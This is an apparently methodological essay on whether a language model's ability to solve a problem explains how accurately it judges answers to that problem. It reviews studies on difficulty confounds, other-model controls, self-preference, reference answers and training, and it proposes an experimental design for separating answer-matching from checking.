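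Inconsistent rankings explain little of this. When students compared the same two questions again, they made the same choice 83 percent of the time, and most changes involved questions next to each other in their ranking. Recall rates also predicted better for questions further apart.

The students knew something about their own memories that the recall rates did not capture. When Nelson and colleagues looked only at pairs of questions with nearly equal recall rates, the student's own feeling had a correlation of 0.34 with later performance, compared with 0.08 for the recall rate. Across all the questions, however, differences in difficulty mattered more than this private knowledge.

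Similarly, another model's record may predict a model's verdicts better than that model's own record does, even if its own record still adds information. Researchers therefore need to test what each record adds to the other, not only which predicts better. They should also base the records on similar numbers of attempts, because an average over 20 other models contains much less noise than one attempt by the tested model and may predict better for that reason alone.

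In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) later compared 106 people's predictions about themselves with predictions by observers who had watched them try to recall the answers and by judges who knew almost nothing about them. The people themselves were the most accurate, followed by the observers and then the judges. The observers' predictions were related to visible cues, such as how long someone took before giving up and how plausible a wrong answer was. Observers can therefore pick up some of what looks like private knowledge by watching.

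Language models seem to have less of an advantage over outsiders. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their past behaviour and asked them to predict how they would behave in new tests. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on data about their own and each other's behaviour, and found that each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Both studies tested self-prediction rather than the judging of answers, but they show how much of a model's apparent self-knowledge an outsider can match.

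### Choosing the other model

The control fails if the other model knows the same things as the tested model. Suppose, in the example, that the other model is also stronger on three quarters of the problems where the tested model is stronger, and on only a quarter of the rest. Its record then gives a gap of 28 points, leaving 3 points instead of 6. If the two models have identical strengths, no points are left, and a researcher would wrongly attribute the whole link to shared difficulty.

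Different models often make the same errors, so using a model from another company doesn't guarantee an independent control. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. This happened more often between models from the same company and between more accurate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

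Picking a model from another family helps only somewhat. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used simple classifiers to read true-or-false verdicts from the internal states of 15 models. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Some of the remaining correlation comes from shared difficulty, which the control is supposed to capture, but the correlation doesn't distinguish this from shared gaps in knowledge.

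Adding more models doesn't remove the biases they share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled 1,000 items, and their errors were so correlated that the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. In about half of the errors on those items, the judge chose "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5 percent of items overall. In a difficulty score based on these nine models, that shared bias would be counted as item difficulty.

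The control can also mislead if the two models differ in ability. A much stronger model might solve 95 percent of the easy problems and 85 percent of the hard ones. Because it solves nearly everything, its results barely distinguish easy problems from hard ones. Sorting the first model's verdicts by whether the stronger model solved each problem then gives a gap of only 11 points. Subtracting that from 31 leaves 20 points, more than three times the correct figure.

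Restricting the comparison to problems that exactly one of the two models solved doesn't remove the confounding by difficulty. In the original example, where the model had no particular strengths, this stronger control would still produce a difference of 14 points. Most of the problems that only the stronger model solves are hard, while those that only the weaker model solves are half easy and half hard.

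A control can mislead even when its overall score equals the model's. One that solves every easy problem and 20 percent of the hard ones also solves 60 percent overall, but its record gives a gap of 33 points, larger than the gap from the model's own record. A researcher would then conclude that the model's own knowledge contributes nothing.

Running the control in both directions can reveal the mistake. Suppose this second model judges 90 percent of answers to easy problems correctly and 50 percent of answers to hard ones. When each model's verdicts are sorted by its own solving record, the gaps in judging accuracy are 31 and 33 points. When they are sorted by the other model's record, the gaps are 33 and 25. If difficulty were the only link between solving and judging, and problems had only two levels of difficulty, the product of the first two gaps would equal the product of the other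 two. The first product is about a quarter larger, so the models' own records must carry information beyond difficulty. With many levels of difficulty, this check is only approximate.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each model's answers to exam questions were correct. Qwen predicted both its own correctness and Llama's better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the answers, since it scored 83.5 percent on the exam and Llama scored 78.3. When they hid the answers, so that the models had to predict from the question alone, the two did about equally well, and neither had an advantage in predicting its own results.

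Finding that a model's internal state predicts its own success no better than another model's does can be misleading when the models succeed on mostly the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal state or another model's. Across all questions, the other model's state generally worked about as well. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics questions. On those questions, signs that the other model will succeed also predict that the tested model will.

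When Ashuach and colleagues tested the classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, classifiers using the model's own state did about 5 percent better than those using the other model's state on factual questions, but no better in mathematics. The 5 percent doesn't apply to questions in general, because on this subset each model succeeds only where the other fails, so any sign that the other model will succeed favors the wrong prediction. Still, the difference between the subjects suggests that an other-model control is more likely to hide model-specific knowledge on tests of facts than on tests of mathematics.

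### Judges that seem to prefer their own answers

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* uses a similar control to study whether judges favour their own answers. It looks at problems where the judge's own answer was worse than a competing one, and replaces the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the better one. The judge, the problem and the better answer stay the same. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often as for its own answer, it can't be favouring its own work.

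On the competition mathematics test MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 54 percent and the substitutes about 34 percent. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers 31 percent and the substitutes about 36 percent, so its apparent self-preference disappeared. Across 37,448 comparisons, the substitutes accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance.

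The reported reduction in self-preference on MATH-500 is almost 99 percent, but this is an average over 11 judges whose results vary widely. Seven judges had reductions above 100 percent because they preferred the substitutes. They offset judges such as Qwen2.5-72B, whose self-preference fell by only 63 percent. That 63 percent is based on only 20 problems.

The results were similar when the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, only substitutes from models of similar accuracy, or only substitutes from other model families.

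Self-preference held up better in a study of programming. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models write programs for 177 problems and then judge whether each program would pass particular tests. For each judge, they took the tests its own programs had failed, calculated the share it wrongly marked as passed, and divided that by the same share for unrelated models' programs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. To control for difficulty, they grouped programs by how accurately the 12 judges had assessed them.

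| Judge | All programs | Judges 50–60% accurate | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

GPT-5's ratio remained high in three of the four groups, while gpt-oss-120b's nearly vanished among the programs that were hardest to judge. Pombal and colleagues conclude that difficulty alone does not explain self-preference. However, their difficulty score includes the judge under test. One judge out of 12 can change a program's score by about 8 points, almost the width of a group, so a judge that wrongly passes its own program can move it into a harder group.

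The comparison also doesn't hold constant whether the judge could solve the problem. The judge's program failed all the tests counted as its own failures, but it passed some of the tests that other models failed. A judge that misunderstands a problem may write a faulty program and then miss the fault when judging it. This would raise the ratio even if the judge would approve the same program from any other model. The substitution method avoids this because the judge has failed the problem in both conditions.

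*Who Judges Matters* (2026) also found that judges still preferred models from their own family after controlling for quality. The family effect rose from 0.270 to 0.301 in log-odds as controls were added.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference on a task without right answers and found almost none. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, and all ten rated every set on seven-point scales. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets an average of 4.88 and other models' sets 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. A regression estimated self-preference at 0.18 points after adjusting for each judge's severity, each model's skill at choosing and each set's quality. The estimate fell to 0.003 when two judges that gave almost every set the same few scores were excluded.

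Judges still rated a set about 0.4 points higher when told that they had chosen it than when told that another model had, whether or not this was true.

### Item fixed effects

With many models, researchers can compare those that solved a problem with those that didn't, using their verdicts on the same answer. They do this by giving every item its own constant in the regression, called an *item fixed effect*:

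log-odds that model m's verdict on item i is right = αᵢ + βsₘᵢ

As before, sₘᵢ is 1 if the model solved the problem and 0 if it didn't. The constant αᵢ can take any value, so unlike a random effect, it doesn't require assuming that an item's difficulty is unrelated to whether models solved it. It absorbs everything about the item that is the same for all judges, including how well hidden a mistake is, which a difficulty score based on solving would not capture.

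The estimate of β then uses only items that some models solved and others didn't. For two models that agree as often as those Ashuach and colleagues studied, such items make up only 20 to 25 percent of the total.

An item fixed effect also makes it impossible to estimate the effect of anything that doesn't vary within an item, such as the length of the answer shown. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) points out that free item effects completely absorb the effect of such properties, and recommends varying them within each item. Solving can be studied with item fixed effects because it varies between models on the same problem.

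Ordinary logistic regression with a constant for every item tends to exaggerate β when there are few models per item. With only two models, the estimate tends to be twice the true value. Conditional logit avoids this by using only the items on which some models' verdicts are correct and others are wrong.

Item fixed effects remove difficulty as a confounder but introduce general ability as one. Suppose Model A solves 80 of 100 problems and judges 85 percent of answers correctly, while Model B solves 40 and judges 55 percent correctly. Neither model's judging accuracy depends on whether it solved the problem. If their successes in solving are unrelated, A alone solves 48 problems and B alone solves 8. On these 56 problems, the model that solved the problem judges correctly 81 percent of the time, and the one that didn't does so 59 percent of the time. The difference arises because the solver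 is usually A, the better judge.

Adding a constant for each model removes this difference. The regression then measures whether a model that has solved a problem judges an answer to it better than the model's general level and the item's difficulty would predict. In the example, A judges correctly 85 percent of the time on both the 48 problems and the 8, so the estimate is zero.

Using a single constant per model assumes that a better judge has the same advantage, in log-odds, on every item. Zhou and colleagues' results make this doubtful, because stronger solvers were much better judges of medium problems but often only slightly better judges of hard ones. A model may also be especially good at one topic, which would improve both its solving and its judging there. Giving each model a separate constant for each topic and difficulty level would help but leave fewer comparisons.

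Little may be left to measure once the regression accounts for general ability. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions required the same knowledge and some models lacked it. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small model. Very little remained after that. But this method detects knowledge that affects many questions and could miss a fact that helps with only one.

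### Proving and checking on the same 31 problems

A recent study of mathematical proofs had all its models judge the same material. For Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, 11 models or model settings tried to prove 31 results at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, four times each. They also judged 91 proofs of the same results, which experts had already marked. A model got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if its reasons agreed well enough with the experts'. The overall judging score is the harmonic mean of the two rates. These are four of the 11 results:

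| Model | Own proofs correct | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Overall judging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 62.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 96.5% | 47.2% | 63.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6% | 95.9% | 32.5% | 48.5 |

Across all 11 models, success at writing proofs had a rank correlation of only 0.214 with the overall judging score. Its correlation was 0.784 with rejecting invalid proofs and −0.492 with accepting valid ones. With so few models, the 95 percent intervals are wide, roughly −0.4 to 0.7 for the overall score and 0.35 to 0.94 for rejecting invalid proofs. The interval for accepting valid proofs includes zero.

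The overall correlation also depends on how the two rates are combined. A harmonic mean favours models whose rates are similar. Replacing it with an ordinary average of the same published rates changes the correlation with writing proofs from 0.214 to −0.16.

Better provers may reject more invalid proofs partly because they are stricter. A stricter judge rejects more invalid proofs and more valid ones, which matches the signs of the two correlations. On the full set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 95 valid ones, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious error. Strictness is probably not the whole explanation, because a model got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also gave sound reasons.

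Since every model judged the same 91 proofs, differences between the proofs can't explain why some models did better than others, but differences in general ability still can.

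## Changing a model's solving while the problem stays the same

A judge can assess the same answer to the same problem with and without a solution available. Difficulty can't cause a difference between the two verdicts, because the problem hasn't changed. This test is more direct than comparing problems, which can't fully rule out difficulty as an explanation, or comparing models, which can't fully rule out general ability.

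Researchers have changed a judge's access to a solution in three ways. They have given the judge the correct answer, to see whether it judges better when it can compare other answers with it. They have trained a model to solve more problems, to see whether its judging also improves, either because it can compare answers with its own solution or because solving and judging use the same knowledge. They have also told the judge to solve the problem first, to see whether it uses its own solution in its verdict.

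### Supplying the correct answer

In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 12 models choose between two answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level science, then repeated the test with the correct answer in the prompt. The six larger models averaged 67 to 82 percent judging accuracy without the correct answer and 93 to 97 percent with it. The six smaller ones rose from 60–70 percent to 83–92 percent. The paper reports that accuracy rose to about 95 percent, which is true only of the larger models.

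Sun and colleagues conclude that weak problem-solving is what limits judging. But a judge told that the correct answer is 10 only needs to check which of the two responses ends in 10. It may be matching answers rather than judging better.

A perfect matcher would score nearly 100 percent, but some models scored well below that. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly in only 75 percent of the science pairs, even when it was given the correct answer. If it used its own correct answers no better than supplied ones, it would still misjudge a quarter of the pairs after learning to solve every science problem.

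In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) separated the questions a judge could answer from those it couldn't. They used 160 expert-written questions on business and finance and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Human annotators marked answers from six models, five of which also served as judges. Each pair of answers contained one right and one wrong, so a gap in judging between the two groups of questions couldn't come from different proportions of right and wrong answers.

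They report Cohen's κ, which measures how far the judge agrees with the annotators beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the right answer comes first in half the pairs, chance agreement is 50 percent, so a κ of 0.30 means 65 percent of verdicts are right. The table gives κ with no reference answer, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with a correct answer written by a person as the reference.

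| Judge | Answered correctly: none | Own | Human | Answered incorrectly: none | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

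Without a reference, every judge did worse on questions it had answered incorrectly. For GPT-4o, the difference in κ was 0.48, or about 24 percentage points of accuracy. The human reference reduced it to 0.09, or about 5 points. The difference also shrank for three of the other judges, but not for Yi.

A correct reference could close the gap whatever caused it, because comparing a final answer with a reference is easy even when the problem is hard. Closing the gap therefore doesn't show that the missing answer caused it. For example, a judge might be able to solve a problem but get lost in the long argument it has to check. A reference would still help, because the judge could skip the argument and look at the final answer.

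Krumdick and colleagues also tested simple programs that picked whichever answer was most similar to the human reference. The best program that counted shared words reached a κ of 0.28, and the best that compared meaning reached 0.35. The judges did much better, so they weren't just comparing wording. The programs' scores don't rule out that the judges were comparing final answers, because a single wrong number barely changes how similar two long texts are.

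### Supplying a wrong answer

A wrong reference answer can reveal that a judge is matching answers to the reference, because such a judge will reject right answers. Some references are wrong by accident. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers supplied with the mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference answer is 0 because of a sign error, but the correct area is 3.

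When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges wrong reference answers, the judges rejected many correct answers. Reference answers to unrelated questions didn't have this effect, so the judges were using the content of the references. GPT-4o sometimes overruled a wrong reference. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of two retirement products, and GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct answer.

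The prompt told judges that the reference was always correct and that they should start by comparing the answer with it. A judge that rejected a right answer may therefore have been following instructions, even if it could have found the error in the reference.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely judges follow such instructions. For each factual question, they used a right and a wrong reference, and paired each with an answer that matched it and one that didn't. The correct verdict depended only on whether the answer matched the reference, so a judge that matched answers to references perfectly would score 100 percent with either reference.

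On school science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent. Across judges, the drop was particularly large when a wrong answer matched a wrong reference. With wrong references, a judge that relied only on its own knowledge would score 0 percent, and one that rejected every answer would score 50 percent. GPT-4o's score therefore fits a judge that accepts an answer only if it agrees with both the reference and the judge's own knowledge.

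GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent, so it behaved almost like a perfect matcher when told to. This makes the matching objection more serious for judges that follow instructions well. The objection is probably also more serious on questions a judge can't answer. Lee and colleagues kept only wrong references that all 13 judges had recognised as wrong, and a judge that didn't know a reference was wrong would have less reason to resist it.

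### The solve-to-judge gap

Supplying an answer doesn't change what the model can solve by itself, but training can. Sun and colleagues designed their training to narrow the *solve-to-judge gap*, the share of problems a model solves but misjudges:

solve-to-judge gap = P(j = 0 | s = 1)

Here s = 1 means the model solved the problem, and j = 0 means its verdict was wrong. The reported range across models is 14.9 to 35.2 percent, but the detailed results run from 13.9 to 37.3 percent.

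This gap is the judge's error rate on solved problems. It can't show whether solving affects judging, or even whether the two are linked, because it leaves out the problems the model didn't solve. A judge that picks at random from each pair has a gap of 50 percent however many problems it solves.

The missing half of the comparison can be calculated from the other published scores. If S is solving accuracy, J is judging accuracy and G is the solve-to-judge gap, then

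judging accuracy on unsolved problems = (J − S(1 − G)) / (1 − S)

| Model | Problems | Verdicts right, solved problems | Verdicts right, unsolved problems | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General knowledge | 66.3% | 57.4% | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 66.3% | 67.8% | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Graduate science | 55.5% | 48.9% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | General knowledge | 83.2% | 59.8% | 23.4 |
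| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Mathematics | 93.1% | 94.2% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Graduate science | 75.5% | 41.9% | 33.6 |

Qwen2.5-7B has a solve-to-judge gap of 33.7 percent in both general knowledge and mathematics, but only in general knowledge did it judge the problems it had solved more accurately than the others. DeepSeek's gap in graduate science is smaller, at 24.5 percent, but its verdicts there vary far more with whether it solved the problem. These differences don't establish that solving a problem improves a model's judging of it, since difficulty could produce them.

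### Training a model to solve or to judge

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model had to write its own solution before choosing between two answers, and it earned half a point each for a good solution and the right choice. They also trained versions rewarded only for the solution or only for the choice, and tested them all on PPE Correctness, a set of answer pairs whose correctness can be checked automatically.

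| Reward | Judging accuracy | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% | 37.3% |
| Solution only | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 21.1% |

Rewarding only the solution made the verdicts worse. This isn't clear evidence against transfer, because a model's verdicts may get worse when training doesn't reward them. The comparison also omits how often the solutions were right before and after training, so we can't tell how much solving improved. Unlike the trained model's prompt, the untrained model's prompt didn't ask it to solve the problem first, which may account for some of the change.

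Comparing the last two rows is more informative, because training rewarded both versions for correct verdicts. Adding a reward for the solution raised judging accuracy by 3 points, which is some evidence that better solving during judging improves verdicts. If the test used about 2,560 pairs, the most the sampling rules allow, the 95 percent interval for that gain is roughly 0.4 to 5.6 points. The gain could also vary between training runs.

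In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. One version of each learned only to solve problems, and another learned only to judge its own solutions. All versions then judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
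|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve changed judging accuracy by 0.4, −4.6 and 4.4 points, an average of almost zero. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that better solving doesn't bring a corresponding improvement in judging.

That conclusion depends on how much solving improved on the test problems. The results reported for the smallest model are majority votes, which count a problem as solved if the most common of many answers is right. Training to solve raised these results by 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5 points on three benchmarks and lowered them by 3.3 points on a fourth. With so little improvement in solving, even strong transfer would hardly change the verdicts. However, majority votes can miss some improvement, because they don't change when the model gives a right answer more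 often if that answer was already its most common.

Training a model to judge also improved its solving, to about the same level as training it to solve. Better judging may therefore cause better solving, because a model that checks its work better can correct its own mistakes. Given partial solutions that contained mistakes, the model trained to judge was better at recovering and reaching the right answer.

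But training a model to judge may also train it to solve. If the model works out its own answer before giving a verdict, rewarding correct verdicts will usually reward correct solutions too. If both skills improved, that would then support the idea that models judge answers by comparing them with their own.

Training can also affect a model's judging without improving the relevant solving ability, for example by making the model stricter or changing how well it follows the response format. Lu and colleagues found that training models to reason can strengthen their tendency to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Training could therefore make a model's judging worse overall, even if knowing more solutions helped it.

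Training on a random half of the problems would remove many of these side effects. Researchers would teach the model to solve that half, then test its judging on both halves. The two halves would be equally difficult on average, and a general change in strictness would affect both. The effect of solving would be

transfer = (judging accuracy on trained half − on untrained half) / (solving accuracy on trained half − on untrained half)

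Suppose the model ends up solving 80 percent of the trained half and 50 percent of the other half, and its judging accuracy is 72 percent on the trained half and 66 percent on the other. Transfer is then 6/30, or 0.2 points of judging accuracy for each point of solving accuracy. The model might have memorised the answers without learning how to find them, so the judging test should include flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

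### Solving the problem before judging it

A judge can also produce its own reference answer by solving the problem first. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point that must lie on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2 and the sum is 8 + 2 = 10. Qwen2.5-7B reached 10 when it solved the problem but preferred an answer of 4 when it judged. After training, it worked out 10 before judging and chose the correct answer.

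When Krumdick and colleagues gave five judges their own answers as references, all five agreed more with the annotators on questions they had answered correctly. On questions they had answered incorrectly, four agreed less and Phi-4's agreement stayed the same. Each change is between verdicts on the same questions, so difficulty can't produce it directly.

The human references helped most on the questions the judges had failed, which is evidence against the explanation that references are less useful on hard questions. The better explanation is that a correct reference helps the judge and a wrong one can mislead it. But several of the individual decreases are small compared with their margins of error. Some of the judged answers also came from the judges themselves, and using a judge's own answer as the reference gives it another reason to prefer that answer.

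Repeated samples on one problem allow a closer comparison, because the difficulty stays the same while the model's solving varies. Suppose a judge assesses the same answer 16 times, solving the problem afresh each time. It solves the problem correctly in 10 samples and gives the right verdict in 9 of them (90%). In the other 6 samples its solution is wrong, and it gives the right verdict in only 2 (33%). Its verdicts are therefore 57 percentage points more accurate when it solves the problem correctly.

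Researchers can repeat this for many items and combine the results with the Mantel–Haenszel formula, treating each item as a stratum. Only items with both right and wrong solutions contribute, so problems that the judge almost always or almost never solves add little. Sun and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt during training, so their training records could support this analysis.

A difference within one item still doesn't prove that the solution caused the verdict. In one sample, the judge's output might happen to include a fact that helps with both solving and judging, such as the signs of sine and cosine in the tangent problem.

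The judge might also copy the answer it is assessing. Its "solution" and its decision to accept the answer will then both be right or both be wrong, depending on whether the answer is right. If the judge copies the answer in some samples and rejects it without solving the problem in others, its solutions and verdicts could be correlated even though it never used a solution of its own.

Researchers can prevent both problems by generating the solutions in separate calls, before the judge sees any answer, and then inserting a randomly chosen right or wrong solution into each judging call. This way, a lucky thought in one call can't affect both the solution and the verdict. The inserted solution might still help the judge through either its final answer or a useful step, and researchers could test which by removing one or the other.

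### An experiment to separate matching from checking

A combined experiment could use 200 problems, each with four solutions written by one model that has no other role in the study. Two solutions are sound. One has a faulty step but still reaches the right answer, as in the tangent example. The last has a faulty step and reaches a wrong answer. Experts mark the first error in each flawed solution. For every solution, the judge must find the first error or say there is none.

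Half the solutions to every problem are sound, so hard problems don't have more flawed solutions than easy ones. The judge sees each solution in separate calls under three conditions: with no reference, with the right final answer, and with the wrong final answer that the last solution reaches. The prompt describes the reference as another person's answer that may be wrong, so the judge isn't told to trust it.

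A judge that only matches final answers would behave as follows:

| Solution shown | With the right answer as reference | With the wrong answer as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (two per problem) | Accepts, correctly | Rejects, wrongly |
| Faulty step, right answer | Accepts, wrongly | Rejects, correctly |
| Faulty step, wrong answer | Rejects, correctly | Accepts, wrongly |

Such a judge cannot find the faulty step even when it rejects a flawed solution, so researchers should score whether it rejects the solution separately from whether it finds the error.

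The solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step provide the clearest test. The right reference will make the judge accept more of them if it is matching, but should help it find more of the errors if knowing the answer helps it check the reasoning. Suppose the right reference changes whether the judge finds the error in 40 of these 200 solutions, 28 for the better and 12 for the worse. That is a net gain of 8 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2 percent of the time.

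Researchers should also measure how often the judge solves each problem without help. If not knowing the answer limits its judging, a correct reference answer should help most on problems it rarely solves and very little on those it always solves. To test whether learning to solve the problems has the same effect as being given their answers, researchers could train the judge to solve a random half of them, then have it judge the same solutions again without references.
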